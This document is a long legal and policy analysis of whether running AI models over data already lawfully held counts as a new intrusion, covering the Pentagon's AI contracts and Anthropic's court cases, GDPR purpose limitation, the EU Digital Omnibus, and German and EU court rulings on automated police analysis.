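This was an improvement because it explicitly mentioned purchased data. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken it. If a model read a million Americans' location histories to find one foreign spy's contacts, the Pentagon could say that it was deliberately tracking only the spy. It could also argue that records with advertising IDs and no names weren't identifiable, although a model might identify many of the people they describe.

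Laws can change too. OpenAI said its contract referred to surveillance laws and policies as they stood then, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. A critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) replied that nothing in the published text would stop the policies from changing. The text partly supports the critic, because it gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but refers only to "applicable" directives on intelligence.

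### Who would notice a breach?

A contractual ban works only if someone can tell when the customer breaks it. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model after delivering it, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to follow its restrictions. OpenAI said its position was stronger because it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances.

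Documents released in September raised doubts about how much the Pentagon wanted that software to block. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI contained it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was final, then withdrew the confirmation. The public still can't check these claims because neither side has released the full agreement.

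An AI company's ban on certain analyses covers only its own models, even if the ban is well enforced. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. If one company's terms forbid an analysis, the Pentagon may be able to run it on the same data with another company's model.

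### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two supply chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract the day after the formal designation. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Government lawyers had argued that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

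On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

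On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would decide whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic for insisting on its terms, but probably not whether the Pentagon may use another company's model to analyse location data it has bought.

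## Does the GDPR's purpose limitation reach new analysis of old data?

In principle, the GDPR's purpose limitation does reach new analysis of old data. A company that lawfully holds personal data under the GDPR must still check each new purpose against the one it collected the data for, whereas an American agency that has bought location records faces no equally general rule. But companies do this check themselves, and regulators rarely see the result. The EU is also considering changes that would make it easier to use old data for AI.

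### What a company has to check

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". A new purpose may differ from them as long as it is compatible with them.

Article 6(4) lists five factors the controller must consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and safeguards such as encryption. If the new purpose is incompatible, the controller needs people's consent or a law that permits the use for an important public aim, such as preventing crime. If it is compatible, the controller can generally rely on its original legal ground, but it must tell people about the new purpose before the new use starts.

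The GDPR presumes that reusing data for research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller follows Article 89, which requires safeguards such as replacing names with codes where the work allows it. Statistics here means totals and averages that nobody uses to make decisions about a particular person. This exception would let a shop count how many customers mention a disability, but not make a list of those customers.

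Under the GDPR, the legality of processing depends on each use of the data, whereas the legality of a Fourth Amendment search is settled at the start. A shop that received a customer's email in 2016 might lawfully use it to arrange a refund then but break the law by using it to assess the customer's credit in 2026. The shop couldn't defend the credit assessment by arguing that only software had processed the email, because the GDPR covers automated processing whether or not a person sees the result.

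### How regulators and judges apply it

The EU's data protection authorities explained the test in a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, written under the directive that preceded the GDPR. They considered phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" usually too vague to count as a specified purpose. They said a company could often study general trends if it kept the results out of decisions about particular customers, but it would almost always need customers' consent to predict their individual behaviour and act on the predictions. The opinion isn't binding, but the GDPR's five factors closely follow the four it proposed.

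The EU Court of Justice applied the five factors in *Digi* (2022). After a server fault in 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It didn't delete the copy after the tests, and about 18 months later an ethical hacker accessed it and told the company. The Court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the old purpose and the new one. It thought the tests probably had such a link, because fixing errors helped Digi provide the service its customers were paying for. But keeping the copy after the tests would break a separate rule, which limits how long a controller may store data.

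*OT* (2022) concerned facts that can be inferred from data but aren't stated in it. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with a limited list of exceptions. A Lithuanian law required the heads of some publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including their partners' names, and a state ethics commission published declarations online. A partner's name isn't sensitive by itself, but the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data because readers could use it to infer someone's sexual orientation.

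In *OT*, the possibility of an inference was enough to trigger the stricter rules, which is nearly the opposite of the American position on inferences. In 2024 the EU court went further and held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

But a good enough model can infer something sensitive from almost anything. If four photographs of a car can suggest its driver's religion, a court that took *OT* literally might have to treat a car park's records as religious data. The Court hasn't said how likely or accurate an inference must be before Article 9 applies.

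*Schrems v Meta* (2024) comes closest to a European mosaic theory. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received Facebook adverts aimed at gay people, although he hadn't stated his sexual orientation on his profile. Meta combined what people did on Facebook with data about their visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that a social network may not combine and analyse all the data it holds for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. Schrems had mentioned his orientation at a public event, but this didn't allow Meta to use data about it from other sources.

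The Court relied on data minimisation, the rule that a controller may process only the data it needs for its purpose. This fills a gap in purpose limitation, because Meta's purpose had always been advertising and checking only for a change of purpose could have missed the problem. A company that wants to run a model on all its data may therefore have to explain why less wouldn't be enough, even if its purpose hasn't changed. The Court left national judges to decide how much data is too much.

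### Ten years of customer-service messages

Suppose a European home-goods retailer has four million customer-service messages from the past ten years. Customers wrote about late sofas and missing screws, but some also mentioned a hip operation or a lost job. One person reading a message a minute, full time, would need about 33 years. At the prices in the earlier estimate, the cheapest models could process them all for about $240.

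The retailer first wants to know which products and instructions cause the most trouble. Later, a manager suggests using the same model to identify customers who seem ill or short of money, so that the company can target adverts and refuse some of them credit.

| Factor | Improving service | Inferring health or solvency |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, because customers wrote to get problems fixed | Weak, except perhaps for customers who buy on credit |
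| Context | Most people expect a shop to learn from complaints | Few people expect a complaint to affect their credit |
| Sensitivity | Some messages mention health, but the analysis doesn't need it | The analysis looks for health details, which have special protection |
| Consequences | Clearer instructions, with little effect on any one customer | Refused credit, or adverts that reveal an illness to the family |
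| Safeguards | The retailer can remove names and report only totals | The retailer needs to know who each customer is |

Purpose limitation would probably allow the retailer to analyse the complaints to improve service, much as it allowed the tests in *Digi*. The retailer would still have to explain why it had kept complaints from 2016, because a company can't justify storing data for a decade merely by finding a use for it later.

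Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data is a bigger obstacle. It applies in addition to the compatibility test, and in a 2023 case about Meta the Court said that a set of data collected together can fall under the ban if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate from the rest. The retailer isn't looking for health information, but the model will still process any message that mentions a hip operation. Taken strictly, the ban could stop a harmless project unless the retailer first filtered out the sensitive messages, which would itself require software to scan them.

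The search for ill customers would almost certainly fail the compatibility test, and Article 9 would generally require explicit consent as well. A search about solvency is harder to assess because debt isn't on Article 9's list of sensitive subjects. A retailer that sells on credit has a real reason to ask whether customers can pay, but a message from 2017 about losing a job is poor evidence of whether they can pay today. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

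The answer could change if the retailer wanted to help. Suppose a customer who is behind on payments writes that they have lost their job, and the retailer uses the message to offer them more time. The inference is the same, but this use is more closely linked to the customer's message and has better consequences for them. Purpose limitation therefore doesn't ban an inference outright, and a regulator who saw only the model's output couldn't tell whether the retailer had broken the rule.

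### A tool that can answer anything

In the example, the forbidden project differs from the permitted one by one sentence in a prompt. An employee could type it in seconds without realising that it needed a new legal assessment.

The GDPR's test applies to purposes, so someone has to decide when a new question amounts to a new purpose. The retailer could describe both "Who complained about late deliveries?" and "Who sounds lonely?" as "customer insight". If its original purpose was broad enough, no later question would count as a new purpose. Such a purpose would be too vague under the 2013 opinion, but many privacy notices still use similar wording.

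Developers of general-purpose models have a better reason to word their purposes broadly, because they can't list everything their customers will do with the models. France's data protection authority, CNIL, accepts this and asks them to describe the type of model and what it will technically be able to do. The retailer couldn't use the same reason, because it knows why it is asking its question.

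The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that purpose limitation conflicts with big data analysis, because the most valuable uses of data are often ones nobody imagined when a company collected it. But the compatibility test doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the new use. If the model turned up reports from 30 customers over ten years that the same heater had scorched a wall, the retailer could almost certainly act on them, even though nobody had planned to look for them. The rule mainly blocks unexpected uses that work against the people who supplied the data. Zarsky's argument is stronger for borderline cases, where a cautious company may abandon useful work because it can't predict what a regulator would decide.

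Training a model on the messages raises a different problem from using an existing model to analyse them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract the data from the model directly or obtain it by querying the model is insignificant. If a model passes that test and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully.

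Purpose limitation can therefore stop applying once data has been used to train a model. Suppose the retailer trained a model to recognise illness from the way people write and sold it to an insurer. If the model contained no information about any particular customer, the purposes for which the retailer had collected its messages would not limit how the insurer used it. The insurer would still need a legal ground to use the model on its own customers' emails. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2025) proposes extending the rule to trained models, so that a developer would have to fix a model's purpose and later users would have to keep to it. That would close the gap, but it would be hard to apply to a model sold as able to do any task.

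The opinion also considers legitimate interests, the legal ground that AI developers most want to use. A controller can rely on this ground without asking for consent if its interest is lawful and clearly stated, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and people's own interests don't outweigh it. The EDPB accepted that developing or using an AI model can meet these conditions in some cases. Whether people could reasonably expect the use is important in that weighing, and the EDPB thought a few lines in a privacy notice might not be enough to create that expectation. The opinion expressly left the compatibility test to national authorities, so it doesn't settle how the five factors apply to old data.

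In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object. Customers who write to a retailer's complaints desk have a much stronger claim than those users that they expected privacy.

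### Who would find out?

Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator can impose them only if it learns of the violation. *Digi* reached the courts because a hacker found the forgotten database, and Schrems could see the adverts he was getting. If the retailer refuses a customer credit because of an old complaint, the customer may never suspect the reason.

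People have a right to ask a company what data it holds about them and why, but few do, and the answer may leave out conclusions the company drew but never stored. Noyb calculated in January 2025 that only about 1.3% of cases before the national authorities had ended in a fine. That figure exaggerates the weakness of enforcement, since many complaints are minor or end in a settlement, but it suggests that a company runs a small risk of punishment if it uses old data in a legally doubtful way. Enforcement can also be slow. Schrems began his case in Austria in 2014 and waited ten years for the Court's ruling.

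Cheap models make this worse because they multiply the decisions a regulator would have to check. When a new analysis of four million messages took months of work, it probably involved a budget, a project plan and a lawyer, but one that costs $240 may involve none of these.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A separate part that delays deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The changes to the GDPR aren't law, but the member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026.

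| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Available case by case | A new article on using them for AI | Keeps a version of the article |
| Sensitive data that ends up in AI systems | No exception for AI | An exception, if the company tries to keep such data out and removes what it finds | Also allows its use in training, with safeguards |
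| Reusing data for research | Presumed not incompatible | Always compatible, with a broad definition of research | An early draft dropped the definition |
| What counts as personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Depends on whether the organisation holding it can identify the person | Keeps the present definition |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the wording of purpose limitation only slightly. Research and statistics would be compatible with the original purpose "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". Data protection regulators support that clarification, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

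The definition of research matters more. The Commission's definition includes "technological development" and allows a commercial aim, so the retailer might describe building its model as research and skip the five factors. It would still have to show that the work met ethical standards and aimed to add to society's general knowledge, which would be hard to show for a secret list of poor customers. The Council's first draft removed the definition, a change that EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The EDPB has drafted guidelines with six factors for deciding what counts as scientific research, according to apd.cat's *The EU sets 6 criteria to decide what data use counts as scientific research* (2026).

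The exception for sensitive data would solve the retailer's problem with stray mentions of hip operations. It wouldn't help the manager who wanted to find ill customers, because the Commission says the exception doesn't apply when a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

Under the proposed definition of personal data, whether the law applied would have depended partly on the cost of analysis. The Commission explains that a company may treat data as not personal if identifying someone would take a disproportionate effort "in terms of time, cost and labour". Data that didn't count as personal when a company bought it could count as personal a year later because a cheaper model had come out, and the company might not notice.

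### The fight over legitimate interests

The article on AI has caused the most argument. In April 2026 the member states explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October they had accepted a version of it. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without replacing names, and people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole.

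noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use personal data from past decades with virtually no restrictions, including data about people who were never their customers, and that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing.

The last point seems right, but the claim about restrictions goes too far if the final law follows the Commission's approach. A legal ground and a compatible purpose are separate requirements, and the Commission's text says all the GDPR's other principles still apply, so the retailer could have a legitimate interest in using AI and still fail the compatibility test. However, that statement is in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges but doesn't bind them as an article does. A company might also argue that the new article is itself a law permitting a new purpose, which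 would let it avoid the five factors. Lawmakers could prevent that argument by adding one sentence to the article.

Supporters say companies need certainty. The Commission argues that clearer rules would cut costs and help European firms compete while keeping the same level of protection. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation", as Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Some supporters of reform thought the Council had weakened the package too much. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised a draft for moving many of the changes out of binding articles and into recitals and regulators' guidance.

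The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, doubt that the AI article would add much certainty. In February they saw no need for a special provision because Opinion 28/2024 already allows legitimate interests in some cases (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected that exceptions for AI would undermine a law meant to treat all technologies alike. That objection is serious here because the five factors concern what a company wants to do with data, regardless of the software it uses.

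The right to object is also weaker than it sounds when a company trains a model. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's data from a trained model. An objection would work better against a retailer that only used a model to read stored messages, because the retailer could leave out that customer's messages next time.

The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). McGrath hoped for a position in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to one member expected the talks to run past February. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was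 split.

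## What happens when courts treat analysis as an intrusion of its own?

European police and intelligence agencies sometimes need a new legal justification to analyse data they already lawfully hold. This requirement comes from judges in Germany, Luxembourg and Strasbourg, not from the GDPR. These judges have treated analysis as an intrusion separate from collection, and their rulings have forced lawmakers to rewrite statutes and barred self-learning software from the EU's screening of air passengers. There is much less evidence that police now analyse less data.

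### An accident witness in hessenDATA

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir and ran it as hessenDATA. The program links previously separate police databases, so an officer can see connections between people, phones, cars and addresses. Hesse passed a law to cover it in 2018. Hamburg adopted a very similar law in 2019 but had not used it by the time the case was decided.

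Suppose a nurse in Kassel sees a car crash and gives the police a phone number. An officer enters it in the case management system, which feeds hessenDATA automatically. A year later, detectives investigating a robbery obtain records of the phones that used a nearby mast, typically about 100,000 entries. If the software compares the two sources, it may show that the nurse was near the robbery. Nobody had suspected the nurse of anything, and the police obtained both records lawfully.

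Hesse said it didn't use phone-mast data for general crime prevention, but the judges found no rule clear enough to guarantee that. The state's interior ministry told the court that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because people became involved as soon as the police recorded anything about them.

*Automated data analysis*, the German Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023, struck down the parts of the Hesse and Hamburg laws that let police run such analyses to prevent future crimes. The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September under strict temporary conditions, including a written explanation in every case. The court didn't rule on a second power, to analyse data to avert a danger, because the complainants hadn't properly challenged it.

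### Why the judges saw a second intrusion

The first reason was purpose limitation. In Germany this is a constitutional rule as well as part of the GDPR, so a new use of police data needs its own justification. The Federal Constitutional Court repeated this in October 2024 in a case about the federal criminal police.

The second reason was that analysis can produce knowledge that nobody had before, which can harm people more than the original collection did. The judges saw nothing unusual in detectives comparing files, but software can combine so many records that the result is close to a full profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships.

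The judges also explained why purpose limitation might no longer be enough. Courts had developed it when people did most of the work of reviewing and linking records, and could get through only so much. American cases rarely show so clearly that a privacy rule depended on slow human work. Police buy analysis software to overcome the limits of human review, and the judges accepted this as a legitimate aim because it makes the police more effective.

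Under the judgment, the analysis affects everyone whose data the software uses, including people it never reports to an officer. In an earlier case about number-plate readers, the Federal Constitutional Court had held by five votes to two that an automatic check interferes with a driver's rights even if it finds no match. This is nearly the opposite of the American view that machine reading is not a search. But the court also said that an intrusion is less serious if the comparison takes seconds and nothing happens to the people who don't match. By that reasoning, software that reads the nurse's record without reporting it still intrudes, but only slightly.

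### How the Court grades an analysis

The more an analysis could reveal, the stronger the reason police need for running it. Lawmakers can make an analysis less intrusive by limiting the data it uses, for example by leaving out biometric records, information from the intelligence services or data about witnesses. They can also limit the methods. Looking up a known suspect's name is a mild intrusion, but it is a serious one to search for statistical oddities without a suspect in mind or to have a machine score how dangerous a person is.

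| What the law allows | What police need before they start |
|---|---|
| Finding dangerous places, or learning no more about people than officers could realistically have found by hand | A use that satisfies purpose limitation |
| More than that, but with tight limits on data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or a particularly important interest to protect |
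| Detailed profiles or open-ended searches of large amounts of data | Both an identifiable danger and a particularly important interest |

Particularly important interests include life, physical safety, liberty and the security of the state. An identifiable danger requires specific facts that point to particular people and to a certain kind of incident in the foreseeable future. A tip that two known extremists have bought chemicals and rented a van would probably qualify, but a general belief that extremists often rent vans would not.

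The judges assessed the two laws by what their wording allowed, not by what the police actually did, even though existing technology couldn't do everything the laws permitted. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, points out that Hesse used only an ordinary algorithm, but its law was broad enough to allow AI, so the Court set its standards on the assumption that police would use it.

The lowest level in the table could matter a great deal for language models. It covers automated work that tells police only what they could realistically have learned without it, "albeit more slowly and laboriously". Using a model to summarise one suspect's 300-page file probably fits, since an officer could read the file in a day or two. Using one to summarise ten million files does not, because police could not realistically read that many, even if it is possible in theory over many decades.

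### Self-learning systems

The judges worried that a self-learning system could refine the profiles officers use, or create new ones, in ways nobody could check. Officials might then be unable to find and correct its mistakes or notice discrimination. Software from a private company or a foreign state could also let outsiders see or manipulate the data.

The judgment allows police to use these systems only with special procedural safeguards. If lawmakers want to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must expressly exclude these systems. The judges didn't set out the safeguards in detail, because the complaints hadn't properly raised that issue, so the judgment is much less clear about how police must check AI than about when they may use it.

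### A wave of new laws

The ruling led to more legislation on police analysis, including in states that had not been part of the case. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new state and federal laws and bills. GFF, a German civil liberties group, tracks the lawsuits in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* and organised many of them itself.

| Police force | What happened after the ruling | Position in late 2026 |
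|---|---|---|
| Hesse | New law in 2023; lawmakers lifted limits on AI in December 2024 | Complaint pending since June 2024 |
| Bavaria | A law allows VeRA, another platform based on Gotham | Complaint pending since July 2025 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Extensive changes to its law in late 2025 | The Court declined to hear a complaint in February 2026; police may still use Gotham |
| Federal criminal police and Federal Police | Government bills would give them similar powers | Still planned in October |

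On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised to create a legal basis for VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). GFF says the Bavarian police used the platform for at least a year without one.

Critics argue that many of the new laws repeat the old problem. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the options the Court gave them, especially the choice of which databases to include. If a legislature excluded data about accident witnesses from analysis, the nurse in Kassel would be protected regardless of the software's capabilities.

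Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to what the police do before any analysis, when they merge records about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. Botta considers this a serious intrusion in itself, and thinks the laws are unconstitutional because they set no time limits for the pool and no threshold for adding someone to it. The claim about time limits isn't quite right for Hesse, where the law sets a usual limit of two years for phone traffic data. But the pool does need its own justification if its records no longer serve the purposes for which the police collected them.

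Experts' views on the federal bills ranged from approval to complete rejection at a parliamentary hearing on 21 September 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, warns that the bills do nothing to stop officers looking for a needle in a haystack from searching the whole hayloft. A month after the hearing, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned.

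The intelligence services have had even fewer rules. The Berlin think tank interface found that they had been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without a specific statute to govern it. On 13 November 2026 the German parliament passed a broad reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190. The Greens, who abstained, complained that it let the domestic service match biometric data against the internet without any meaningful threshold, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The party expects the reform to face serious difficulties at the Constitutional Court.

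### Air passengers and phone networks

The EU Court of Justice has faced similar questions in cases about air travel. Airlines hold passenger name records, which include itineraries, payment details and luggage information. In Opinion 1/15 (2017), the Court considered a planned agreement to send these records to Canada, where software would check them against databases and models of suspicious travel before the passengers landed.

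The Court said the EU couldn't conclude the agreement as drafted. The models had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person had to re-examine each match before officials acted against a passenger. Once Canada had let travellers in, officials would need new circumstances to justify using their stored records, and would normally need approval from a court or an independent body. These requirements are structured like the warrant that American reformers want for Section 702 queries, although the grounds needn't amount to probable cause.

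In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court upheld the EU's law on passenger records but interpreted it narrowly. The law lets police compare passengers with "pre-determined criteria", which the Court said excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges also worried that if nobody could tell why a program had flagged a passenger, a human reviewer couldn't check the match properly and the passenger couldn't challenge it.

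Human review was already catching many errors. In 2018 and 2019, officers who reviewed each case found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a French law that let the government make phone and internet companies run software over their customers' traffic and location data to look for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The Court held that this screening interfered with the rights of everyone it covered, whatever happened to the data afterwards. A state may order it only while facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time and open to binding review by a court or independent body.

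The German threshold depends on facts about a particular danger and the people involved, while the EU Court's condition for mass screening, which applies in France, depends on the situation of the whole country. France's highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the country faced a terrorist threat that met this condition. If such a threat lasts for ten years, a government could keep renewing its screening order without ever having grounds to suspect most of the people it screens.

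### From interception to reading

The European Court of Human Rights took a more gradual approach in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception that Edward Snowden had revealed. It divided the process into four stages: an agency intercepts and briefly stores communications, applies search terms to them, has analysts examine the matches, and then keeps, uses or shares the results. The right to privacy applies at every stage, but the interference grows as the process moves towards an analyst reading about an individual.

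On this view, the first stage is a fairly minor intrusion if the agency discards most of the messages at once. The Court therefore allowed bulk interception in principle but required safeguards from start to finish. The British system failed because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, and because warrant applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. Analysts also didn't need internal approval before using a term linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address.

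This approach is a compromise between the strong human-observation test and the Fifth Circuit's view that scanning a database searches every account in it. It is harder to apply to a language model, which can carry out the second and third stages at once. If a model reads a million messages and writes a note about each, the agency has so far only run software over them, which looks like the second stage, but the notes may contain what an analyst would have learned at the third. To preserve the ruling's logic, a court would have to consider how much the model had worked out about each person and whether anybody could see those findings.

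### A warrant to examine, and a lighter version

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also directly controls the examination of data an agency already has. It defines a bulk personal dataset as a collection of personal data, such as travel records, in which most of the people are of no interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. An agency needs a warrant to keep such a dataset and examine it, even if it obtained the data lawfully. A minister issues the warrant, a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the agency may examine the data only for purposes the warrant lists.

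A single warrant can allow any number of searches for the listed purposes, and it can cover a whole class of datasets. An analyst must still have a good reason to look someone up, but no judge reviews that reason beforehand.

In 2024, Parliament created a lighter process for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as some published material. An agency's head can authorise these datasets, and once a judicial commissioner has approved a category, the agency can add datasets to it without asking the commissioner each time. The agencies had argued that the full process was too slow for public data, including data they wanted for training AI. A government-commissioned review by David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, had supported the change.

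A simpler process seems reasonable for a collection of encyclopedia articles, but the test is applied to one dataset at a time, and a model can combine several. A professional register, local news reports and public photographs might each qualify for the simpler process, yet together they could show where someone works, which protests they attend and who stands next to them. The mosaic problem would then recur in a system that was meant to regulate examination.

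### Did the police analyse less?

Hesse offers the best test, because figures exist from before and after the ruling. In late 2022 its police were using hessenDATA in around 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them under the crime-prevention power that the Court then struck down. If the ruling had ended that kind of work, use should have fallen to about 2,000 cases a year.

Instead, journalists reported about 15,000 uses a year in 2025. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) cite that figure in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a statement to the Court for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that supports the complaint against Bavaria's law. They calculate about 60 uses per working day and take this as a sign that police use the software for everyday work. A "use" may not be the same as a "case", so the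 numbers don't prove an increase, but they make a large fall unlikely.

The same journalists reported that Hesse hadn't reduced the amount of data in the system. It had hidden some results from the roughly 2,000 officers with access, while the software kept processing the underlying records. Hiding results helps somewhat, because an officer who can't see the nurse's name is less likely to question the nurse. But the Court had held that the processing itself was an intrusion, and by the journalists' account, the processing hardly changed.

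The ruling led North Rhine-Westphalia to rewrite its law, and Hesse had to tell its lawmakers and the public much more about which data the software uses. Police must also meet written conditions that a judge could enforce. As far as anyone outside the police can tell, the ruling mostly changed the legal basis for analysis and had little effect on how much of it police do. The Court's decisions on the pending complaints will show whether it thinks that is enough.

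### Rules written for simpler software

The EU Court's limit on self-learning systems may not fit language models very well. Developers usually leave a model fixed between releases, so it doesn't change its own criteria while an officer is using it. A government lawyer could reasonably argue from the Court's wording that the limit doesn't cover such a model. But the Court was also concerned about opacity, and someone who asks a fixed model to "flag likely drug smugglers" still can't say exactly which criteria it applied.

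A better way to comply might be to use the model earlier, to derive a rule from past cases, such as three short trips in a month on tickets paid for in cash. Officials could test the rule for errors and discrimination, approve it and run it with ordinary software. The criteria would be fixed in advance and open to inspection, though the police would lose much of the model's ability to assess unusual cases.

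The German approach adapts more easily because it depends on what an analysis can reveal, not on a precise definition of AI. But a general-purpose model can do almost everything on the Court's list of serious methods. A statute that simply allowed police to use one would have to meet the highest threshold, even if officers only wanted to translate letters. Lawmakers can avoid that by naming the permitted tasks in the statute.

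Hesse's lawmakers chose vaguer limits. The law requires methods that are reliable and largely free of errors and discrimination. Kurz and colleagues say it is so open-ended that two completely different programs could both satisfy it, and they argue that today's language models can't meet its standard. That last claim is too broad, since police can check a translation against the original. It is much more convincing for a model that searches millions of records for suspects, where errors are harder to find.

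In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) writes that police analysis tools will usually also count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, and thinks many of the constitutional limits are still unsettled.

### What the thresholds cost

The police say the restrictions leave them with outdated tools. Peglow, who chaired the German detectives' association BDK, complained that officers fighting criminal and terrorist networks were working as they had 20 years earlier, even as crime moved online. Hesse's government told the Court that police struggled to find the relevant information with conventional searches, especially when time was short. When proposing its law, the government cited the failure to share information about the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders across Germany.

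These arguments are serious, but they mostly support connecting files about a crime that has already happened or a danger that police can already describe. The judgment allows both if the law is precise enough. Neither Peglow nor Hesse's government gave the Court or the public a count of attacks that police missed because of a threshold. Such a count would be hard to produce, since nobody knows what a forbidden search would have found.

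Treating analysis as an intrusion probably most hinders open-ended searches that begin before anyone has a suspect. The judges accepted that a search less tied to the facts of a specific case is more likely to turn up signs of an unknown danger. They made such searches harder to justify anyway, because they are also the most likely to bring someone like the nurse under suspicion. A government trying to find an unknown terrorist cell therefore has good reason to object, and more reason as software improves.

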